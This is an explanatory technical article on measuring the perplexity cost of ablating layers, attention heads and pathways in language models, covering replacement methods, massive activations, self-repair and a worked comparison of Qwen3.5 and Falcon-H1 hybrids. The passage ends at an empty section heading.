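# Using the perplexity cost of removing components to predict which parts of a language model can be removed or reused

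## What the measurement is and what it is meant to predict

Ablation means disabling one component of a trained neural network while leaving its other weights unchanged. In a language model, the component may be a whole layer, part of a layer, or a pathway that runs through every layer. To measure the damage, researchers run the model on a sample of ordinary text, once intact and once with the component disabled, and compare how well the two versions predict each next piece of text. They usually make this comparison using perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

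Engineers use the rise in perplexity to judge how much the removal harms the model. They want to know which layers they can drop from a model that is too slow or too large for their hardware, and whether the remaining part can do a less demanding job. The measurement requires text but no training or labelled answers, and it takes minutes on a small model. However, it measures only how well one model predicts one text, which is not enough to decide what to delete or reuse.

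### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for such models.

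A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. A final step converts the last vector into probabilities. This additive design makes removal possible. If one layer contributes nothing, the next still receives a vector of the right size, with one term missing from the sum, so the model keeps running, though perhaps badly.

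A standard layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: while the model processes one token, attention brings in material from the vectors of earlier tokens. It consists of several heads, which operate in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *BlockPruner*, write the two steps in this form:

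X′ = Attention(LN(X)) + X

X″ = FeedForward(LN(X′)) + X′

Here X is the stream as it enters the layer, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. Each line adds a block's output to the existing stream, so an experimenter can remove either block as easily as the whole layer.

Softmax attention, the ordinary kind, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and linear attention instead update a fixed-size summary of the text at each token, so their computation grows only in proportion to length. A hybrid language model combines softmax attention with one of these alternatives. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies one hybrid of each main type. Falcon-H1 is parallel, with both mechanisms side by side in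 every layer. Qwen3.5 is sequential, with only one mechanism in each layer. A pathway is all the components of one kind in such a model, taken together.

Mixture-of-experts models vary the feed-forward block instead. Each layer has many alternative versions of this block, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. The others are unused for that token, which makes experts tempting to remove.

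### From probabilities to the perplexity ratio

The loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. During the test, the model receives the correct preceding text at every position, a procedure known as teacher forcing, so its own mistakes never feed back into its input.

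Perplexity is exp(*L*), where *L* is the average loss per token. Sebastian Raschka gives an equivalent form, the geometric mean of 1/*p* over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If *p* is 0.25 for every token, the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that guesses uniformly over a vocabulary of *V* tokens has a perplexity of *V*. Some writers therefore describe perplexity as an effective number of choices. Raschka accepts this only as an intuition, because the spread of probabilities varies widely between positions.

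Now let *L*₀ be the average loss of the intact model and *L*₁ the average loss on the same text with the component disabled. The perplexity ratio *R* is

*R* = exp(*L*₁) / exp(*L*₀) = exp(*L*₁ − *L*₀)

The ratio *R* is the exponential of the rise in average loss, so ln *R* equals that rise. This holds for any model, provided both runs score the same tokens. *R* is also the geometric mean, over all tokens, of the correct token's old probability divided by its new one, which is roughly the typical factor by which the removal cut that probability.

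A text of four tokens is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average loss | Perplexity | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Component A disabled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Component B disabled | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.41 |

Suppose a text has four tokens. Disabling component A halves the probability of two of them, while disabling component B cuts the probability of one to a quarter and leaves the other three unchanged. The perplexity ratio is 1.41 in both cases, so it can't distinguish mild, widespread damage from severe, local damage. To address this weakness of averages, Raschka suggests looking at per-token losses and at separate results for different kinds of text.

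Differences in loss are easier to compare than differences in perplexity. In the toy case, a rise of 0.35 nats takes perplexity from 2.83 to 4, an increase of 1.17. On a harder text, where the intact model's perplexity is 20, the same rise takes it to 28.3, an increase of 8.3. The removal divided the probabilities by about 1.41 in both cases, but the increase in perplexity is about seven times larger on the harder text.

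Rises in loss are also easier to combine than perplexity ratios. If removing one component raises the loss by 0.1 nats and removing another raises it by 0.2, the natural guess for removing both is 0.3. A measured rise of 0.9 would show that each component had been compensating for the other's absence. Averaging the rise in loss over repeated trials also gives less weight to extreme results. If two random removals give perplexity ratios of 10 and 1,000, their arithmetic mean is 505, just over half the larger ratio, while their average rise in loss corresponds to a ratio of 100.

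For small effects, the choice between the ratio and its logarithm hardly matters, because exp(*x*) is close to 1 + *x* when *x* is small. *Perplexity*, part of the documentation for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, compares two number formats for storing the weights of Llama 3 8B. The ratio of the two perplexities is 1.000404, and its logarithm is 0.000404. Nothing is removed from the model in this comparison, but the arithmetic is the same. The ratio can also be measured more precisely than either perplexity. Each perplexity is about 6.23 with an uncertainty of 0.038, or 0.6 per cent, which is too large to detect such a small change. The uncertainty on the ratio is 0.000086, about seventy times smaller in relative terms, because the same tokens are hard for both versions and most of that shared noise cancels.

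The figures are still not directly comparable between models. A different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the same text differently, which changes what "per token" means. Raschka suggests measuring per byte or per character in that case. Ablation within one model keeps the tokenizer fixed, but the experimenter still has to hold the text, the amount of preceding context and the set of scored tokens constant.

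### Three claims behind one number

A reported perplexity ratio can seem to support three different claims: that the component affects text prediction in the model as it stands, that the loss in performance from deleting it is acceptable, and that the component or the rest of the model will be useful elsewhere.

The ratio is direct evidence for the claim about present effect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a component's importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the same model with the component ablated, and a rise in loss is one such gap. The paper also points out that this gap mixes two kinds of damage: later layers lose information they relied on, and the replacement value may give them wrong information. A large ratio can therefore overstate how much useful information the component carried. Showing that a component matters *more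 than others* also requires a matched random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen components.

Even a well-controlled ratio describes only the trained network it was measured on. Borobia and colleagues state that switching off a component after training is not equivalent to training a model without it, though researchers call both "ablation". *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model* (Koutsiaris, 2026) uses the second method, training five variants of a small hybrid from scratch. The variant with attention alone reached a perplexity of 315 and the variant with the state-space branch alone reached 239, while two versions with both reached 231 and 240. Because each variant was trained only once and the parameter counts were unequal, Koutsiaris offers the results as hypotheses about that implementation. They can inform the choice of which architecture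 to train, but they don't estimate what would happen if someone switched off attention in the finished hybrid, where every other part had learned to work with attention present.

A claim that part of a model can be removed with acceptable damage needs a stated limit on the damage, tests on the tasks the model is for, and a measured benefit. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) report task accuracy and generation speed alongside perplexity. They cut LLaMA-7B by about a fifth, using two different scores to choose which layers to remove, and then lightly retrained each shortened model. Choosing layers by perplexity gave a perplexity of 17.7 on Wikipedia text and an average accuracy of 61.9 per cent on seven commonsense tests. Choosing them by a gradient-based score gave a worse perplexity, 20.2, but a better accuracy, 63.5 per cent. Both shortened models took 1.9 seconds to generate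 a test passage, against 2.4 for the original. A rival method that made the layers narrower instead of removing them reached almost the same perplexity, 17.6, but the resulting model took 3.0 seconds, longer than the original.

Even a pruned model with lower perplexity than those produced by other methods may be too inaccurate for some products. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) presents a method that gave the lowest average perplexity of those compared in most settings. When it removed 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 67.79 to 57.21 per cent, compared with 42.59 per cent for a competing method.

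A claim that part of a model can be reused has to be tested in the new use. One such use is to run what remains after the removal as a draft model, which takes less compute than the full model and proposes tokens for it to accept or reject. The relevant results are the acceptance rate, as measured in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), and the time saved. Another use is to carry the component itself into a converted model, for instance by keeping a few of a transformer's attention layers and replacing the rest with linear attention. The relevant result is then the converted model's quality after training. A perplexity ratio might still predict either result with little compute, but establishing that correlation takes a fair number of models or components.

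### From single units to whole layers

The underlying definition dates from the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky worked with networks of a few units and wanted to know which ones they could remove. They argued that large outgoing weights were a poor guide to a unit's importance because the effects of several connections may cancel. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this directly takes a complete pass through the training data for every unit, so they approximated it with a derivative.

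Mozer and Smolensky also found that the ranking of hidden units depended on how they measured error. In one small network, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the exception unit ranked higher, at 0.033 against 0.029 for the rule unit, because squared error is almost zero on cases the network gets nearly right.

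Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the same definition to individual weights. They too judged direct testing too laborious, so they estimated each weight's effect from second derivatives. In a digit-reading network with 2,578 free parameters, the sum of the individual estimates matched the real damage for roughly the first 800 deletions and then fell below it. They also removed an entire layer from an earlier, larger network. Squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task. These old experiments on small networks are not evidence about language models, but Kim and colleagues' figures show the same kind of mismatch between the error that guides the cutting and the result the user cares about.

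Direct testing became practical again once researchers scored larger components instead of single weights. A model with seven billion weights may have only 32 layers, so researchers can score every layer with 32 runs over a short text, without computing derivatives. Kim and colleagues did this with ten samples from a collection of books. *SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024) scored layers by average loss. This gives the same ranking as perplexity, which is the exponential of average loss and so rises with it. Zhong and colleagues extended the approach to score attention and feed-forward blocks separately. By 2026 such methods had become familiar baselines. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), for example, includes both *SLEB* and *Shortened LLaMA* in its comparison of pruning methods.

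## How to take a component out of a trained network

The residual stream is a sum, so disabling a component means choosing what to add in place of its output. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. Two replacements for the same few numbers can give very different perplexity ratios, such as 1 and several million.

Let *a*(*x*) be the vector that a component adds to the stream when the model reads text *x*. The common interventions are these:

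| Intervention | What replaces *a*(*x*) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Nothing: the component does not run | What happens if an engineer deletes this part? |
| Zeroing | 0 | The same, measured without rebuilding the model |
| Mean replacement | E[*a*(*X*)], the average output over many texts | How much does the model depend on the way the output varies between texts? |
| Resampling | *a*(*x*′), the output on another text drawn at random | How much does it matter that the output belongs to this text? |
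| Counterfactual replacement | *a*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is *x* with one relevant detail changed | How much does the component contribute to handling that detail? |
| Optimal ablation | *ĉ*, the constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from this part? |

### Skipping and zeroing

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write a transformer layer as

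*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁)

where *h* is the stream and *F*ₗ is everything the layer's two blocks add to it. Skipping the layer gives *h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁, and so does setting *F*ₗ to zero. The predictions are identical. Only the running time differs, because a typical zeroing experiment still computes *F*ₗ and then throws the result away. A researcher can therefore measure with zeroing what an engineer will later ship with skipping.

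Two mistakes break the equivalence between zeroing a block's output and skipping the block. The first is zeroing the stream *h*ₗ instead of the block's output *F*ₗ, which erases everything in the stream, including the original token vector. The second is overlooking bias terms, constants that some models add at the end of a block. In Li and Janson's notation, an attention head computes a short vector *z*, and the model then adds *zW* + *b* to the stream. Setting *z* to zero leaves *b* in place, whereas skipping the block removes it.

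Skipping or zeroing a component is the right choice for deciding whether to delete it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeroing for this reason and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal". The same reasoning applies to models that stop early. Li and Janson point out that reading a prediction directly from an intermediate layer amounts to zeroing every later layer.

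Removing the same component can have different effects in different architectures. If attention is zeroed in a layer of a sequential hybrid such as Qwen3.5, the layer can no longer move information between tokens, whereas a layer in a parallel hybrid such as Falcon-H1 still can through its state-space branch.

### Replacement values

A component's output can be split into a reference mean that is the same for every text and a deviation that depends on the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* does for heads. Zeroing the output removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". The mean carries no information about the particular text, but training adjusted all the later weights with it present.

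Mean replacement takes little compute and is repeatable, so it is a sensible default for testing what information a component carries. However, the average may be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that writes +5 and −5 equally often has a mean of 0. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model responds linearly and the loss is squared error, but neither condition holds in a language model. *Thinking Sparks!* also reports that the practical versions of mean replacement often separated important groups of heads from unimportant ones only weakly.

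Resampling avoids unnatural values because every replacement is a value the component produced on some text. However, it also introduces noise and misinformation, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". They illustrate it with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information is removed, the best remaining prediction is 50–50, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the component's value is instead replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Resampling suits experiments that need realistic activations and can average over many draws.

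Counterfactual replacement limits spoofing by taking the replacement activation from a carefully chosen text. To study how a model predicts the right name in a sentence, for example, an experimenter swaps the names and leaves every other word alone. This is the natural choice for narrow, designed tasks. Ordinary text has no such matched pairs, so the method has little use in measuring perplexity, though it is a good standard of comparison.

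Optimal ablation searches for the least harmful constant:

*ĉ* = argmin over *c* of E[loss(model with *a* set to *c*, intact model)]

No replacement that ignores the current text can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Let *g*(*c*) be the average loss when the component's output is replaced with a constant *c*. Zeroing and mean replacement each pick one value of *c*. Resampling picks *c* at random, so its average loss is an average of *g*(*c*), which can't be lower than the smallest value of *g*(*c*). Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so they find a good constant, but not necessarily the best one. Their method is preferable when the aim is to measure information and there is enough compute to run a short optimisation for each component.

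The constant that replaces a component can also be kept in the deployed model. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods already leave a trained constant in place of a removed block, so the shortened model adds one stored vector instead of running the block. If an engineer is willing to do this, the perplexity increase under mean or optimal replacement predicts the deployed model's quality.

### How much of the importance survives a better constant

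Li and Janson compared these methods on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They disabled each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. Both this gap and the ln *R* of a perplexity test are in nats, but ln *R* is calculated only from the probabilities given to the tokens that actually came next.

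| Method | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean replacement | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing zero with a better constant removes 89 per cent of the importance measured under zeroing. The average gap falls by 94 per cent. The ranking of the components also changes, and the ranking under zeroing agrees least with the carefully matched counterfactual test.

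The difference persists when most of the model is replaced. Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections between components and replaced the rest. The best selections they found under optimal ablation had a gap 62 per cent smaller than the best under mean replacement, and 88 per cent smaller than the best under resampling. They concede that a tuned constant may activate routes through the network that the intact model did not use for the task, which would make the removed parts look less important than they were.

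These figures come from one small model and one sentence pattern, and GPT-2 may be an extreme case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1 per cent of units most involved in various grammatical tasks, both by zeroing and by mean replacement. Across tasks, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The paper attributes this to mean activations, which are almost exactly zero in the first five but often not in GPT-2. However, the experiment used a single average pooled over all units, so the high correlations arise partly because both methods inserted nearly the same value.

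Zeroing and mean replacement agreed more clearly in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Disabling five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points with zeroing and 36.3 with mean replacement. Disabling five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) also ranked the first feed-forward block highest whether it swapped, zeroed or averaged the block's output, although the size of the effect varied.

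The replacement method matters more when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else than when the experimenter replaces only those few. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that three replacement methods gave results within seven points of each other when used to remove a chosen set of components. When only that set was kept, the original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases after replacing the other components with zeros, but in 3 per cent after replacing them with resampled values. Other measurements of what a small remainder of a model can do will probably be just as sensitive to the method.

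### False alarms from massive activations

Removing numbers that carry no information about the text can still produce an enormous perplexity ratio. The clearest example is the massive activation, a single number in the residual stream that is far larger than its neighbours. Sun and colleagues loosely define it as having a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers they displayed meet this definition. They occur in two fixed positions of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557 and varies little from text to text.

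Sun and colleagues changed these few numbers at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, a factor of about 1,170. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity overflowed to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting the numbers to their averages instead left perplexity unchanged, at 4.88 in the 13B model and 5.47 in the 7B model. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of ordinary activations, and performance did not fall.

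Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a much wider range of models. A selection of their results on Wikipedia text shows how far models differ:

| Model | Intact perplexity | Set to zero | Ratio after zeroing | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 5,250,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 2,540 | 7.26 |
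| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.1 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 1.11 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 1.01 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 1.00 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, and no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. An experimenter therefore has to test each model.

The Mistral figure also shows that lost information can't be the whole explanation. Uniform guessing would give a perplexity of only about 33,000, the size of this model's vocabulary. A perplexity of 26 million means that the damaged model often assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

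Removing massive activations disrupts attention. The weights that a softmax head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Sun and colleagues show that tokens with massive activations attract most of this weight, and that they contribute nearly the same value to a head's output at every position. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Without the massive activations, the weight goes to other tokens, and later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

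A single block can be responsible for both a model's massive activations and its attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed only what the first layer's feed-forward block writes at the first token of LLaMA3 8B, and the attention sinks vanished at every depth. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), massive activations appear once a single number in the block's input passes a threshold. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that number averages about 8.8, while the activations it triggers reach about 400. An early block can therefore have a huge perplexity ratio because it supplies a constant.

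Models also don't seem to need massive activations to predict well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) trained Llama-style 7B models with different optimisation settings and found that the size of the massive activations varied largely independently of perplexity. Sun and colleagues removed the need for them by training models with explicit bias terms added to attention.

The ratio still correctly predicts that deleting the block without replacing it will break the model. The mistake is to conclude that the block does a lot of computation on each text, or that nothing requiring less compute could replace it.

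Mean replacement can cause the same false alarm if the mean is taken over all positions. A single value of 2,557 in a passage of 4,096 tokens averages out to about 0.6, so replacing it with the mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. Owen and colleagues therefore computed separate means for first tokens and later ones. Li and Janson never zero the output at the first position, reasoning that it is the same for every text.

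### Self-repair and false reassurance

A low ratio can also mislead, because later parts of a network may make up for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and tracked the logit (the raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities) of the model's preferred next token.

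The researchers compared two measures of each layer's effect on the logit being studied. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output is replaced with outputs from 15 other prompts and later layers are allowed to respond. Since removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it, the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

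Later layers accounted for the difference. When the team disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to add much more to the preferred token's logit. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the compensation. Compensation was never complete on average, so removing an important layer still had some effect. Removing early layers, however, did great damage even though they had almost no direct effect.

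McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways a network compensates for a removed layer. In the first, called backup, a later attention layer takes over. In the second, feed-forward blocks that normally push the preferred token's logit down push less when the layer promoting that token is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a small example of the second. An early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*.

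In the subtraction example, 0.3*x* is a fair measure of what the pair achieved together. Backup is more misleading for someone deciding what to delete. Suppose components A and B can each supply the same fact, and B does so only when A has not. Removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, because the other still supplies the fact. If the loss is 2 nats with either present and 3.5 with neither, the perplexity ratio is 1 for each removal alone and about 4.5 for both. A list of single removals would therefore put A and B among the safest parts to delete.

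*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Knocking these heads out reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. In a 2026 reproduction, *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three main name movers with their means, and the preference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. But when they disturbed one head at a time and held the other heads at their normal outputs so they couldn't compensate, disturbing any of these three lowered the preference more than disturbing any other head did.

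Backup can also appear and disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small model with published training checkpoints. At step 2,000, disabling both heads did much more damage to the layer's representations than disabling either alone. By the last checkpoints, disabling one of them did nearly as much damage as disabling both.

Self-repair is not confined to factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found partial repair that varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the logit rose above its original value. Roughly 30 per cent of the effect came from the normalisation step, which divides the stream by a scale *S* proportional to its length. If *S*′ is the scale after the removal and *D* is the change in the head's direct effect, then for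 a head in the last layer, with nothing else responding,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × *D*

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and its removal shortens the stream so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the remaining stream is divided by a smaller number, not because another component has compensated. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, the scale shrank on every high-impact token under zeroing, on 99 per cent of them under mean replacement and on 91 per cent under resampling. They recommend either freezing the scale or avoiding zeroing. That is good advice for studying what a head does, but a deletion forecast should leave normalisation running, as it will in the deployed model.

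Recent work suggests that much self-repair is ordinary behaviour that becomes visible when a component is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, even when no component has been removed. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still shows self-repair, so correction between neighbouring layers can't be the only cause.

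In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models judging whether statements are true or false. They gradually varied the signal in a few key neurons and measured what later units contributed to the verdict. In 68 of 81 units, the contribution changed almost in a straight line. Most of these units counteracted the signal, and did so less as it weakened, with no sign of a backup switching on at some threshold. The evidence covers only one kind of question measured at one token, plus the name task in GPT-2 small, so it does not rule out true backup elsewhere.

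Their account also explains why the measured repair depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so the neutral value is 3, halfway between them. Zero is on the same side of neutral as the value for "false" but three times as far away, so zeroing the neuron exaggerates the "false" signal. If the two values were 1 and −1, zero would be neutral.

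### Choosing an intervention and checking it

1. Start from the decision. To forecast a deletion, skip or zero exactly the part that will go, and leave normalisation running. To measure the information a component carries, use an optimal constant if there is compute to fit one, and otherwise a mean taken separately for the first token and for later ones.

2. Repeat the measurement with a method of the other kind, on the same tokens. Zeroing and mean replacement make a good pair because they differ only in the constant part of the output. Compare the rises in loss.

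3. If zeroing is costly and mean replacement is cheap, suspect a missing constant. Zero the component again but leave the first token's position alone. If most of the damage disappears, the component's main service was probably to set up an attention sink. An engineer can then try storing the constant and deleting the rest. A perplexity above the vocabulary size points the same way.

4. If mean replacement is the costlier of the two, distrust the average, which may be a value the component never produces. Resampling over many draws or fitting a constant will show whether the damage is real.

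5. If both are costly, keep the component for now. Before saying how much information it carries, fit the optimal constant, since both simpler methods can overstate the damage severalfold.

6. If both are cheap, look for a backup before calling the component unused. Disable it together with later components of the same kind, particularly any whose contribution grows when it is gone, or hold those components at their normal outputs and measure again. Then test the complete set intended for deletion in a single run.

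## A worked case: two hybrid models with one pathway switched off

Training might leave one of a hybrid model's two pathways almost unused. Earlier researchers had found this in Transformers converted into hybrids after training, which relied almost entirely on attention and bypassed the linear pathway. In *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether the same is true of models trained as hybrids from the start. They switched off each pathway in turn in two small models, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on five benchmarks.

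The sequential model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers. According to Qwen's model card, they form six groups, each with three linear-attention layers followed by one softmax-attention layer, and every layer has its own feed-forward block. The softmax-attention layers are 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, counting from zero. The parallel model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 layers, each with parallel attention and state-space branches. The control was Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary Transformer with 24 layers.

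### Working out the ratios

Borobia and colleagues report the average loss on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. With Qwen's attention layers off, for example, the ratio is

*R* = exp(6.44 − 2.03) = exp(4.41) ≈ 82

The other three ratios follow in the same way:

| Model | Condition | Loss | Rise in loss | Perplexity | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Intact | 2.03 | | 7.6 | 1 |
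| | Attention off | 6.44 | 4.41 | 625 | 82 |
| | Linear attention off | 12.50 | 10.47 | 268,337 | 35,200 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Intact | 1.73 | | 5.6 | 1 |
| | Attention off | 2.88 | 1.15 | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| | State-space off | 5.69 | 3.96 | 295 | 53 |

The losses are rounded to two decimals, so a ratio calculated from them can be wrong by about 1 per cent. A companion paper on drafting by Borobia and colleagues gives Qwen's perplexities to three decimals, 624.843 and 7.624, and their ratio is 81.96.

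Without its linear-attention layers, Qwen did slightly worse than uniform guessing. Its ratio was 35,200, while guessing uniformly among the 248,320 entries in its vocabulary would give about 32,600. Falcon's vocabulary has only 32,778 entries, so uniform guessing would give a ratio of about 5,800. Its perplexity of 295 without the state-space pathway is poor, but far better than guessing.

### Different ratios, similar accuracy

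The benchmarks cover exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Condition | *R* | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Intact | 1 | 48.9 | 35.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 28.5 |
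| | Attention off | 82 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| | Linear attention off | 35,200 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Falcon | Intact | 1 | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 22.3 |
| | Attention off | 3.2 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 22.7 |
| | State-space off | 53 | 22.4 | 3.0 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |

With attention off, Qwen's ratio is 26 times Falcon's, but both models fall to about 25 per cent on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the score expected from guessing, and both fail all 100 of the GSM8K problems. Falcon's accuracy is already this low at a ratio of 3.2, so the greater damage to Qwen could hardly lower its scores further. Falcon therefore needs attention for mathematics and exam questions, even though its ratio is only 3.2.

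HellaSwag scores follow perplexity more closely. With attention off, Falcon kept about 45 per cent of its lead over guessing and Qwen about 34 per cent. With the other pathway off, each kept only 6 or 7 per cent. A plausible reason is that the HellaSwag task, choosing which of four endings best continues a passage, is close to ordinary text prediction.

Falcon's TruthfulQA score rose by four points when Borobia and colleagues switched off its state-space pathway. They suggest that the damaged model may have become less confident in misleading answers. The intact model may also have had little accuracy to lose, since it scored 22.3 per cent.

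A perplexity ratio of about 3 can go with a moderate loss of accuracy on some tasks and a severe loss on others. In *Qwen3.5-0.65B-Base-Rearchitected*, the developer oopere removed layers 9, 20, 21 and 22 from the base version of the same Qwen model. Perplexity on a collection of stories, how-to guides and textbook-style passages rose from 7.34 to 24.29, a ratio of 3.3. Before any retraining, accuracy fell from 54.9 to 44.0 per cent on HellaSwag and from 67.5 to 56.3 per cent on an easier set of science questions. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 50.9 to 8.4 per cent. The comparison with the Falcon experiment is loose because the text and most of the benchmarks differ.

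### Why 82 and 3.2 are not comparable

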